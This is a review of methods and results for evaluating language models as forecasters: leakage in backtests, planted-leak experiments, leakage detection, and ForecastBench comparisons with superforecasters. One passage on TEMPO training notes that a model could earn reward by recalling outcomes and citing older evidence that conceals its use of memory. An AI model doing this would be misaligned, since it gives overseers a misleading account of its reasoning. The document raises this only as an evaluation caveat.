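The models in Li and colleagues' test saw only the question, with no web access. The simplest baseline, a constant forecast equal to the share of questions that resolved yes, scored 0.216 (lower is better). On the later questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The larger of the two older Qwen models scored 0.210, not significantly better than the constant forecast, and the smaller scored 0.234, significantly worse.

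Leakage from training probably does not explain the Claude models' lead. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score of the six, and its stated cutoff was March 2025, well before any of these events resolved. So the models' forecasts did separate more likely events from less likely ones, at least a little. But Li and colleagues did not compare the forecasts with market prices, and a simulator of fairly ordinary human opinion might have done as well.

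Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared forecasts from 15 models with market prices on 208 Manifold questions, using a score where lower is better. The market's closing prices scored 0.098 and the average of the models' forecasts scored 0.266. This comparison was unfair to the models, because traders could follow the news until each question resolved and the models could not. Douven therefore also compared each model with the market price at its training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best single model, scored 0.273, while the market price from the month of its cutoff scored 0.132. Each model's score was between 1.6 and 2.6 times that of the market price at its cutoff.

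The matching is imperfect because some markets opened only after a model's cutoff. For these, Douven used the opening price, which may reflect news from after the cutoff. Excluding all the questions where this could have happened, and some others, still gave ratios between 1.4 and 2.7.

Some of the 208 questions had resolved before the models' training cutoffs, so their answers may have been in the training data, yet the models still did worse than the market. Leakage usually improves a model's score, so this result is easier to trust than a win would have been.

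On the 94 questions that resolved after every model's stated cutoff, the average of the models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Memorised outcomes had probably improved the larger models' scores most on the original set, since the gap between large commercial models and small ones was 36% there but 9% on these questions. A formula fitted to older questions to combine the 15 forecasts did better, apparently by using differences between the models' errors, but its score of 0.241 was still only slightly better than always saying 50%.

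Douven explains why Schoenegger and colleagues' models did so much better against humans. The 925 volunteers in that study each gave a forecast at one point in time, much as the models did. Manifold's traders chose which questions to bet on, could bet repeatedly and reacted to each other, so the market price was a much harder benchmark.

### Forecasts with screened search

Human forecasters read the news, so a model without search is at a disadvantage. Murphy allowed searching but put four barriers between the model and the outcome:

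- The search engine, Brave, returned only pages dated before the as-of date.
- A second language model read each result and threw out any that seemed to contain later information.
- Tools that fetched data such as share prices stopped at the as-of date.
- The system could not open the web pages that would settle the question.

He then had a different language model check 2,272 search results from half of the test. It classified 341 as containing later information, and the screening had removed 320 of these. The other 21 leaks made up 1.5% of the 1,377 results that reached the forecasting model. Because that model read many results per question, it saw at least one leak on 14 of the 76 questions for which it searched the web. Nobody checked these classifications by hand, and one flagged page contained only a link whose title gave a later date.

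Murphy points out a gap in the barrier on data. Cutting off a series at the as-of date does not undo later revisions to earlier values. Paleka and colleagues mention the energy company Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many databases no longer hold the original figures, so a backtest set in 2000 could include numbers that no investor had at the time.

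Murphy's 400 questions came from two rounds of ForecastBench in autumn 2025. Half were from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half were about statistical series such as share prices. He reports a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecast scores 100. His results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, converted back to Brier scores, were as follows.

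| Questions | Murphy's system | Comparison forecast | Was the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 from markets and forecasting sites | 0.026 | 0.034 (market price or crowd forecast) | No |
| 200 about statistical series | 0.139 | 0.174 (how often such events happen) | Yes |

The system clearly beat only a base rate, which requires no judgement about the particular case. Where human forecasts existed, its lead could have been luck, and the system saw those forecasts before giving its own. The result therefore does not show that the model's forecasts were more accurate than human belief. Murphy also says the result does not establish how well the system would do in a live test.

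Wang and colleagues used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and combined two sources. One was a fixed archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July 1, 2026, along with old versions of Wikipedia articles. The other was a live web search in which a language model screened every page except Wikipedia articles, which the system replaced with old versions.

The screening model was given neither the question nor the answer. This avoids a problem with another benchmark, Agentic Time Machine, whose filter is given the answer. It blocked a genuine forecast of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast turned out to be right. Hiding good forecasts like this one makes a test unfairly hard, though the test would be too easy if the filter hid bad ones instead.

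Searching improved the scores of all eight models that could use it. El Lahib and colleagues found that clean pages didn't help, and the difference may be that the newer models could choose what to search for and read. Even so, the best score was about 0.17, and on about a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. On the 54 questions where Wang and colleagues could compare the models with Polymarket prices, the best three models did slightly better than the market. Assuming the same spread of 0.1 per question as before, the standard error over 54 questions is about 0.014, so a slight lead is only weak evidence that those models forecast better than the market.

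Two weaknesses make that lead harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues say that some of the questions were written with the outcomes visible. Most of the models were also released after July 1, so the tests relied on their stated training cutoffs. However, the best model scored only about 0.20 without search, which suggests that the models had not memorised many of the answers.

### What the safeguards cost

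A frozen archive of web pages is the most reliable protection against leaky searches, because a page saved before the as-of date cannot contain later news. But the model can read only the pages that were saved. Some archives also have to be planned in advance. The benchmark BTF-2 collects pages for each question while the question is still open, so it can't be extended to a period that has already passed. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using an existing general news archive from Common Crawl, a project that copies much of the web.

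An archive also needs a search tool that is unaffected by later events. BTF-2 ranks its saved pages with live Google results, so its ranking may still favour stories that later became important. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword matching or an older search model instead, but warn that both may return pages that are much less useful.

Screening live pages also removes useful information. Murphy's filter threw out 577 results that passed the second check, or 30% of all those that passed. It rejected one page on the usual weather in Dijon because the page mentioned June 2025. Wang and colleagues withheld 16% of roughly 300,000 pages, including some that were probably harmless but had no clear date. A model that loses to the market under these conditions may have lost because the traders could read more. Removing pages can also inflate a score. Paleka and colleagues describe an article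 that originally pointed to the wrong outcome and was later updated. The original would have misled someone forecasting at the time, but filtering removes the updated article, so the model never reads the misleading evidence.

Testers can avoid logical leakage by using only questions for which they could have confirmed any possible answer by the date of the test. In January 2024, this rule would exclude "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" but allow the same question with "before 2024." The rule shrinks an already small supply of questions and removes most of those about the distant future.

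When a model's stated cutoff is unreliable, Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months between that date and the first question. The strictest version uses only events after the model's release, but the tester then has to wait for events to happen, which a backtest is meant to avoid. Developers have also been releasing models sooner after their cutoffs and replacing them faster, so the period from which a tester can draw questions keeps shrinking. Short periods allow only short-range forecasts, and skill at those may not carry over to longer ones.

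### What a clean backtest could show

Suppose a tester accepted all these restrictions, so that the questions predated the outcomes, every possible answer could be checked, the archive was frozen and the model was older than the events. If the model then beat the human forecasts from the same as-of date, the result would be nearly as informative as a win in a live test.

A backtest would still differ from a live test, which allows only one attempt at each question. Researchers can rerun a backtest and adjust the system each time until it happens to suit those particular questions. They can reduce this problem by setting some of the questions aside until the system is final.

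A clean backtest would also let a tester vary what the model reads, which is hard to do after a live test. The tester could run the same model on the same questions with no articles, with the full archive, and with the archive minus every page that offers a prediction. If the model still beat the old market price in the last case, it would be less likely to be repeating forecasts it had read. It could still be pooling what people knew at the time, since the remaining pages would contain much of it.

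With the same spread of 0.1 per question, a test would need about 1,600 independent questions to detect a true lead of 0.005 over the market at twice its standard error. Murphy had 200 questions with human forecasts, and Wang and colleagues had 54 with market prices. An earlier run of Wang and colleagues' method produced 300 Polymarket questions for a single date, so a tester could reach 1,600 by combining several dates. Using several dates would also help because questions from any one date often depend on the same few events, such as an election or a war, and 300 of them may give much less information than 300 independent questions.

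## Experiments that measure leakage from training data

Testers can throw out a bad question or freeze a search archive, but they can't remove what a model learned in training. They therefore need to know how much of a good backtest score comes from memory.

Language models remember outcomes, at least in economics. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked models for past values of economic and financial series, and the models often gave the exact figures for dates before their training cutoffs. Telling the models to use only information available by an earlier date did not prevent this, and neither did masking names and other identifying details. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also warn that models may have memorized more than a test detects.

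However, a model may recall a number without using it in a forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to measure how much memorised outcomes improve a forecasting score.

### Why the usual check fails

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier ones, the tester suspects that it memorized the answers.

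Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. If the stated cutoffs are right, no outcome could have been in the training data, and the check should find no leakage. They measured each model's lead over the crowd forecast as the crowd's squared error minus the model's, then compared the lead on the earlier half of the questions with the lead on the later half.

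Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) failed, doing significantly better on the earlier half by 0.044 to 0.061. The likely reason is that a model's information becomes outdated. Training data that stop in January are much more relevant to the world that March than a year later. Training text also covers the period just before the cutoff more densely than earlier periods. Even without leakage, a model's accuracy therefore depends on how far a question is from the cutoff, and this can look just like leakage.

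The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff, so its questions covered the shortest period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, from March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. The size of the gap seems to depend mainly on how long a period the questions cover. Staleness may not be the whole explanation, since a longer period may also include different kinds of questions, but a change in the questions wouldn't involve leakage either.

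Zhang and Stadie take the shrinking gaps as a sign that the stated cutoffs are right, but a model's gap would have shrunk in the same way if its training data had run a few months past its stated cutoff and stopped before March 2026.

### What scores alone leave open

The problem with the check does not depend on those five models. Let *m* be a model's observed loss (here its average Brier score), *m*₀ the loss it would have had using only legitimate information, and *L* the leakage. Then

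*m*(*x*, *g*) = *m*₀(*x*, *g*) − *L*(*x*, *g*),

where *x* is how hard the question is, for example as judged from the crowd forecast, and *g* is the time from the training cutoff to the resolution date. If *g* is negative, the question resolved before the cutoff, and *L* is zero or more. If *g* is positive, *L* is zero, because the model cannot have read about the outcome. The inflation, *B*, is the average of *L* over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

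After the cutoff, the tester observes the honest loss itself, but before the cutoff, only the honest loss minus the leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores are therefore consistent with every value of *B* from 0 up to 1 minus the average loss observed before the cutoff. Scoring more questions makes the observed loss more precise but does not narrow this interval.

Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff. Its score without leakage might also be 0.15, or it might be 0.20, which would mean leakage of 0.05. It could be as high as 1 if the model would have been certain and wrong every time without its memory. That is implausible, so a tester might assume that the model without leakage would do at least as well as a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The interval for *B* then runs from 0 to 0.10. The upper end is still about fifty times the lead over the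 crowd that Phan and colleagues reported in 2024.

Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage either. A model that scores 0.20 on both sets of questions may have no leakage, or the earlier questions may have been harder and the model may have remembered enough outcomes to offset that. Lopez-Lira and colleagues similarly conclude that once a model has seen the outcomes of economic events, any forecast it makes of them could come from either skill or memory.

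### How much a partial memory saves

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that memory pulls the honest forecast, *p*₀, some fraction *w* of the way towards the outcome, *y*. The model's forecast is then

*p* = (1 − *w*)*p*₀ + *wy*.

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives *p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*p*₀ − *y*), so the pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − *w*. If the honest Brier score on the question is *b*₀ = (*p*₀ − *y*)², the score with leakage is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀, and the saving is

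*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀ · *w*(2 − *w*).

If *w* is 0.5, the score falls by 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of *b*₀, so a half-strength memory gives three quarters of the benefit of a perfect one. For example, a model that would give an event a 40% chance without any memory of the outcome scores 0.36 if the event happens. A half-strength memory raises its forecast to 70% and lowers its score to 0.09. Even *w* = 0.3 gives 51% of the full benefit.

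The factor *b*₀ matters just as much. If an event happened, perfect memory of it could lower the Brier score by only 0.01 when the forecast without leakage was 90%, but by 0.81 when that forecast was 10%. So leakage improves scores most on surprising outcomes, provided the training text covered them.

This is a problem for testing whether a model tracks truth beyond human belief. Suppose the crowd gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, and ten of them happen. The crowd is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.090. A model simulates the crowd's forecasts exactly but also has a faint memory of every outcome, with *w* = 0.3. It gives 37% to the ten events that happened and 7% to the rest, and scores 0.044, about half the crowd's score. The ten events that happened account for 90% of the improvement. To the tester, the model would seem to have predicted events that the crowd thought unlikely, when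 it had only combined the crowd's beliefs with leaked outcomes.

Leakage can improve a model's score even if the model remembers only some of the outcomes. If it remembered only one of the ten upsets, at half strength, its average score would improve by 0.006, or about 7%.

The formula leaves out misleading memories, such as a confused recollection of a similar event. These would lower a model's score, and in a real backtest they could cancel some of the benefit of accurate memories.

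### A jump at the cutoff, or a clean second model

The tester cannot measure the leakage from scores alone and has to add something from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie propose two options.

One is to look for a jump at a known cutoff. Honest knowledge should fade gradually as questions move past the cutoff, while memory of outcomes stops there. If the loss suddenly rises from one side of the cutoff to the other, the size of the rise measures the leakage just before it:

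*J* = (loss just after the cutoff) − (loss just before it) = *L* just before it.

Economists call this a regression discontinuity. It needs no second model, but it can miss leakage. Text about an event takes time to appear and reach a training set, so a model may have learned little about the last weeks before its cutoff. An outcome just after the cutoff may also have been practically settled beforehand, as in an election with decisive polls. Both effects make the jump smaller. The jump also measures leakage only for questions near the cutoff, so correcting a whole backtest requires assuming what the loss without leakage would have been further back.

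The other option is to compare the model with a control that cannot have seen the outcomes. Suppose the model's Brier score rises by 0.06 from questions before its cutoff to questions after it, while the control's rises by 0.04 on the same questions. Staleness and harder questions would account for a rise of 0.04 without memory, so the estimated leakage is the remaining 0.02. Adding this to the model's pre-cutoff Brier score gives a leakage-adjusted score.

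The control need not be as accurate as the model under test, but its accuracy without leakage has to change over time in the same way. A weak model makes little use of recent knowledge, so its loss may hardly rise, and the comparison then counts the better model's recent knowledge as leakage. Zhang and Stadie illustrated this with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. They estimated its leakage at 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo, although neither estimate was significantly different from zero.

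### Planting the leaks

Zhang and Stadie tested these methods on leaks they had planted themselves. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base on the same 95 million tokens of Wikipedia text, mixed with news-style documents about forecasting questions that had already resolved. Another model wrote these documents. One copy's documents stated the outcomes, and the other copy got the same documents with the outcomes left out, so both gained the same background knowledge but only the first could memorise the answers.

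The experiment used 988 questions on which the original model was not already confidently right. Zhang and Stadie randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 documents, and measured how much better the leaky copy's Brier score was than the clean copy's. With no documents about a question, the difference was −0.003, consistent with zero. It was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16, and 0.063 with 64. A single news story can therefore improve the Brier score by more than the gap between a good forecasting system and the crowd.

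They also tested whether leakage is largest on surprising outcomes. At 64 documents per question, the leaky copy's advantage was 0.010 on the fifth of questions where the clean copy's forecasts had been best, and 0.128 on the fifth where they had been worst. The formula predicted the results well for most groups but overestimated leakage in the worst one, where the documents moved the forecasts a smaller fraction of the distance to the outcome.

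Sorting questions by the clean copy's errors exaggerates this pattern, because the worst group includes questions on which that copy was merely unlucky. Zhang and Stadie therefore sorted the questions again by how uncertain the crowd had been in advance. The pattern disappeared, with advantages of 0.068, 0.068 and 0.053 from the most certain third to the least certain. A confident crowd can be wrong, so uncertainty is an imperfect measure of surprise. Still, the formula had predicted 0.127 for the least certain third, so it is better as a guide to where leakage can be large than as a way to calculate it.

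The jump-based method detected the planted leak. At the date where the planted outcomes stopped, the measured jump was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one, and there was no significant jump 120 days earlier. The clean copy had improved on the original model by 0.036 on the questions its documents covered, so recent knowledge alone did not cause a false alarm.

However, the jump was about twice the true benefit, which averaged 0.024 per question. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", and the leaky copy had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This made its forecasts worse after the planted cutoff, where "yes" was more common, and that accounted for part of the jump.

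The documents were unusually concentrated, and the experiment used only one model and a light form of further training. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch on text that included copies of test questions and answers. Sixteen copies raised accuracy on those questions by about 21 percentage points, and 256 copies by 40. Hubble tests ordinary question answering, so it cannot separate leakage from recent knowledge, but it suggests that memorisation also inflates scores when the leak happens in the main stage of training.

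### Results for leading models

For real models, nobody knows the true amount of leakage. Zhang and Stadie tested for it on 1,646 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Using MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 as controls, they found no significant jump at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. In another comparison, five models all did better on questions that resolved before July 2025 than on later ones, but once Zhang and Stadie subtracted the change in GPT-5's scores, none of the five showed significant leakage.

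Zhang and Stadie found the exception in a third comparison, which had a better control. ForecastBench archives models' live forecasts, which cannot contain leaked outcomes. They compared GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts with the archived live forecasts of two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini. GPT-5.5's lead was 0.078 larger in the 90 days before its December 2025 cutoff than in the 90 days after it (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

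The jump also appears with other window lengths. It is 0.087 when the comparison covers 60 days on each side of the cutoff, and 0.061 when it covers 120. But there were only 60 questions in the 90 days before the cutoff, and the method sometimes finds jumps where there should be none. It found a significant jump of 0.030 at April 1, 2026, four months after the cutoff, and jumps of up to 0.048 at other dates. The lower end of the confidence interval for GPT-5.5's jump is larger than any of these false jumps.

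It is harder to reconcile with the first comparison, in which GPT-5.5's jump was only 0.034 and not significant. Zhang and Stadie point out that the controls in that comparison had cutoffs in January 2026, so they may have memorised the same outcomes as GPT-5.5. Subtracting their scores would then hide some of GPT-5.5's leakage. This explanation is plausible, and the live forecasts are the cleaner control.

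I think the jump is fairly good evidence that GPT-5.5 remembered some outcomes from late 2025, but I wouldn't use it to estimate how much to subtract from the model's score, because the jump in the twin experiment was about twice the benefit from memory and the ratio for GPT-5.5 is unknown.

The null results are weaker evidence than the detection. The tests had an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if it was at least 0.046 to 0.111, depending on the model. The system in Murphy's backtest beat the human forecasts by 0.008, so leakage five times that size could easily have gone undetected. The comparison with GPT-5 could also miss leakage because Qwen3.5's training data may include outcomes from both before and after July 2025; its developer gives the cutoff only as 2026. If Qwen3.5 remembered both sets equally well, the estimated leakage would be zero.

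The jump method does detect leakage on programming tests, where leakage is well documented. LiveCodeBench dates its programming problems by the contest in which they first appeared. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had an advantage over control models that was about 9 percentage points larger on problems from before their own cutoffs than on later ones. Neither showed a significant jump at the other dates that Zhang and Stadie tried.

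### Leaks in the reasons a model gives

A tester can also look for leakage in a model's explanation of its forecast. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single factual claims and searched the web for the earliest date on which each claim could have been public. They weighted each claim by its Shapley value, which is the average change in the forecast from adding that claim to various combinations of the others. The leakage score is the share of the total weight on claims dated after the as-of date. If three claims have weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is too recent, the score is 60%.

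They applied the method to 2,769 questions and three models. On the 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, the models were told to use only earlier information. Their scores without search were 5.2% for Qwen3.5, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the 827 questions that resolved after the cutoffs, the scores were between 0.2% and 0.6%, mostly because models had invented claims with late dates. The method therefore seems to detect real memories with few false alarms. Letting the models search by date raised the scores because of the leaky search results that El Lahib and colleagues measured.

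This approach can miss leakage because a model can use a memory without mentioning it. When Qwen3.5 checked its own explanations for late information, its leakage score fell from 5.2% to 1.6%, but its Brier score got worse by only 0.006. The claims it removed may not have helped its forecasts much, or the memories may still have influenced the forecasts after it removed them from the explanations.

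The same doubt applies to training a model not to leak. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) had a model write several answers to each question and list dated evidence for each answer. If any answer cited something from after the as-of date, every answer was rewarded only for avoiding such claims, with a reward of 1 for none, 0.61 for one, and less for more. The model was rewarded for accuracy only when none of the answers contained such claims. On predicting stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court decisions, this training cut leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. Where older evidence was informative, the models' predictions also improved by 6–13%.

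That improvement is hard to interpret because the training questions came from a period that both models' training data might already have covered. A model could earn the same high reward by reasoning better from old evidence or by recalling the outcome and citing older evidence that happened to support it.

### Models trained in date order

The most direct way to rule out memory is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Researchers have built families of small models this way, with a new version for each year. They can use these models to measure how well a model scores on a memory test when the answers were not in its training data.

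In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a model only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date. The model was much less likely to answer anything other than "unknown" for dates after the cutoff. In *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar adapted this test to the US economy by asking models whether the first official estimate of economic growth for a given quarter between 2000 and 2024 had been above 2%. They scored the answers by how often a model rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, so guessing should score 0.5.

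Models that could not know the answer did not always score 0.5. One version of ChronoGPT, a family of models with successive training cutoffs, had read nothing from after 2011 but scored about 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards. It could not have remembered those quarters, so it must have tended to answer "strong" or "weak" for certain dates in a way that happened to fit the period. A tester who compared its score with the 0.5 expected from guessing could have mistaken the difference for memory.

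Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared seven ordinary open-weight models with a chain of ChronoGPT versions, using for each quarter a version whose training text ended the year before. The chain scored 0.48, and the ordinary models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six of the seven did significantly better than the chain, which suggests that they had memorized which years had strong growth. Most of them were also larger than ChronoGPT, so the comparison can't separate memorization from ability. The ordinary models' lead over the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training text also covered the whole period, was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

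Arunkumar and colleagues also found a stated cutoff that was too late, which is a less familiar error than one that is too early. OLMo-2's developers have made its training text searchable, and the last Federal Reserve statement the researchers could find in it was from November 2022, about a year before the stated cutoff. Anyone looking for a jump in OLMo-2's scores on this subject at the stated cutoff would therefore be looking about a year too late.

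Remembering the growth figures did not measurably improve the models' forecasts. Arunkumar and colleagues had each model read the Federal Reserve's statements and minutes, and added its readings to a statistical forecast of current economic growth for 150 dates between 2012 and 2024. With models that could have known the outcomes, the typical error ranged from 0.9% larger to 3.4% smaller than with the date-ordered chain. An improvement had to reach about 9% to 13% for the test to detect it reliably, and whether most of the models helped or hurt the forecast depended on whether the sample included 2021. The test therefore can't show whether these models used remembered figures when they read the documents.

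With a large date-ordered model, a tester could use past events instead of waiting for new ones. For example, the tester could give a model trained only on text up to 2015 a decade of resolved questions at once, as long as nothing in the questions or search results revealed the answers. But the model families that Arunkumar and colleagues used have only 1.3 to 1.55 billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose forecasts rival the crowd's. A developer would have to retrain a leading model from scratch for each cutoff date. Even then, as Zhang and Stadie note, a model old enough not to have seen any of the answers would be too out of date to stand in for the current model under test.

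## Live tournaments against crowds, professionals and superforecasters

A live test rules out every kind of leakage, because no outcome exists yet when the model forecasts. But a model may outperform people in such a test even if its forecasts reflect only what people already knew.

### What a live test leaves open

Some events are nearly settled by the time people forecast them. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver worldwide in the first quarter. Anyone who answers such a question in late March is mostly estimating deliveries that have already happened. De Neufville (2026) recounts in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that, for another Metaculus question, an AI system read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. At least part of the answer was probably already public, in a form few human entrants were likely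 to read.

Settled questions also make good and mediocre forecasters get similar scores. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are practically settled, and two forecasters both score close to 0 on them. On the other 20, one scores 0.15 and the other 0.20. Over the whole set, the gap of 0.05 shrinks to 0.01, which would be hard to tell from chance. So a model may tie with human experts because most of the questions were easy.

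AI systems can also do far more research than a person can in the same time. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. He is a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company whose system read the Ethiopian results, so he has an interest in its success. But he says he doubted a year earlier that such systems could compete. He now thinks people often rely on judgement because the full analysis would take too long.

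If he is right, a system could beat every human entrant just by reading more than they do. A live test can't rule out that a winning system is only pooling what people have written.

### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who never met

ForecastBench starts a new round every two weeks, with 250 questions of each of two kinds.

| | Market questions | Dataset questions |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Prediction markets and forecasting sites | Templates filled in from data series on conflicts, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia facts |
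| Example | Will a human set foot on Mars by 2030? | Will there be more riots in the Philippines in a given 30 days than the average over the past year? |
| What a tournament entrant sees | The shown price | The current value of the series, with an explanation |
| Human forecast to copy | Yes | No |

A system can do well on market questions by copying the market price it is shown. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast to copy, and hardly anyone has an opinion about, for example, next month's riot count in the Philippines. But a forecaster can look up how often the count has risen above its average before. The Forecasting Research Institute says language models may have an advantage on these questions because they are good at looking up data and working out base rates.

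The human side of the comparison is the panel of 39 superforecasters from July 2024. Most of the AI systems now on the leaderboard didn't exist then, so they have answered different questions from the panel, and raw Brier scores would reward whoever got the easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. For dataset questions, it uses a statistical model that treats each score as the sum of two parts and some noise:

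score of forecaster *i* on question *j* = *a*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ + noise,

where *a*ᵢ stands for how inaccurate the forecaster is and *d*ⱼ for how hard the question is. Forecasters who answered both old and new questions make it possible to estimate the two parts separately. Here is a simple case with invented scores.

| | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | did not answer |
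| Older model | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Newer model | did not answer | 0.14 |

The newer model's raw score is worse than the superforecasters'. But the older model scored 0.06 worse on the 2026 questions, so under this method those questions count as 0.06 harder. Subtracting 0.06 from the newer model's score gives 0.08, which is 0.02 better than the superforecasters' score, even though the model and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions.

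The adjustment works only if the older model was as good a forecaster in 2026 as in 2024. If half of its decline came from outdated knowledge, the questions were harder by only 0.03, and the newer model's adjusted score is 0.11, which puts it 0.01 behind. Zhang and Stadie found that leading models perform worse relative to the crowd as their information ages, so the adjustment could make new systems look better than they are. The current values supplied with each dataset question should reduce this error, since even an old model can read them.

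Market questions avoid this problem because ForecastBench measures their difficulty by the market's Brier score. The comparison then assumes that the markets have not become better or worse at forecasting since 2024.

### From a gap of 0.020 to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an update published by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in October 2025, reported that superforecasters still had a clear lead over the best model, GPT-4.5. The superforecasters' difficulty-adjusted score was 0.081 and GPT-4.5's was 0.101 (lower is better). The superforecasters had achieved 68% of the possible improvement over always forecasting 50%, and GPT-4.5 had achieved 60%. The general public's median forecast had dropped to 22nd, from second a year earlier.

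Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models had improved by about 0.016 a year since GPT-4, which scored 0.131. If that continued, the models would catch up with the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters answered none of the same questions, so both the gap between them and the projected date depended on the adjustment for question difficulty.

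The Institute then opened the benchmark to outside teams. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by early 2026 two of these teams' systems had tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One, from xAI, averaged eight forecasts from an early version of Grok 4.20 with access to web search and a programming tool. The other, from the start-up Cassi, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning. If the result is far from the market price, a model reconsiders the forecast. This last step improved the score by nearly 0.01.

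The gap had narrowed by 0.003 because the superforecasters' score had worsened to about 0.085, although they had made no new forecasts. The best model score had not improved, since Grok's 0.102 was slightly worse than GPT-4.5's score in October. The scale shifts as more questions resolve, so scores published on different dates are not comparable. Dominus found a larger shift on the 0-to-100 index that ForecastBench also publishes, where the superforecasters fell 4.7 points in four months only because the rescaling constant had changed.

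In spring 2026, the superforecasters' lead on market questions was still large. Their Brier score was about 0.039 and the best AI system's was 0.059, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). Good Judgment also warned against drawing strong conclusions from ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which ranks new systems after about ten days using only dataset questions. Four Google DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still did by April.

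In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems had likely matched superforecasters. The best was an improved version of Cassi's system, which ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions. No named system had done that before. On dataset questions, AI systems had matched the superforecasters in May, and 17 submissions now ranked above them on the preliminary leaderboard.

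The claim of parity rests on a significance test. It calculates how likely a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would be to trail them by at least the observed margin through chance alone. That probability was 41% for Cassi, 16% and 15% for two submissions from xAI, and 14% for one from Google DeepMind. All four are above the usual 5% threshold, so the Institute called these systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

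That is weaker than showing they are equal, because a noisy test also gives high p-values. Assuming roughly normal errors, a p-value of 0.14 means the 95% interval for the gap runs from a small lead for Google DeepMind's system to a deficit nearly three times the one observed. Cassi's result is much closer to a real tie. However, hundreds of forecasters have appeared on ForecastBench, and the top one has probably had some luck.

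The Institute warns about extrapolating from 2024 and says that results may shift as more questions resolve. It also says that the confidence intervals are more consistent with parity than with a win for the AI systems.

### A baseline frozen in 2024

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses. In *Not So Fast*, the company replied to the Institute that AI systems had improved for two years while the human baseline stayed the same. It also objected that the 2024 panelists had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives.

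Good Judgment stands to lose business if clients believe that software forecasts as well as its staff, but its objection about teamwork is sound. In the Good Judgment Project's experiments, teams outperformed individuals, so the 2024 panel's results probably understate what superforecasters can do.

Other parts of the reply are weaker. Good Judgment says that no language model has equalled its superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no figures and admits that the sample is small. It also cites US interest-rate decisions. About a week before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, its superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, the market's forecast was in the low 90s, and the forecast of an AI system tested by the *Financial Times* dipped below 90% before catching up. The Fed did cut rates, but a market forecast of 92% would have a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than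 the superforecasters' perfect score, and a single correct forecast doesn't show that 100% was justified.

A better criticism is that a lead on some of these questions may not carry over to the ones Good Judgment's clients tend to ask, which are about new risks with little data. One of the Institute's examples of a market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup. Anybody can start from a database of past goals to answer that, much as with a dataset question.

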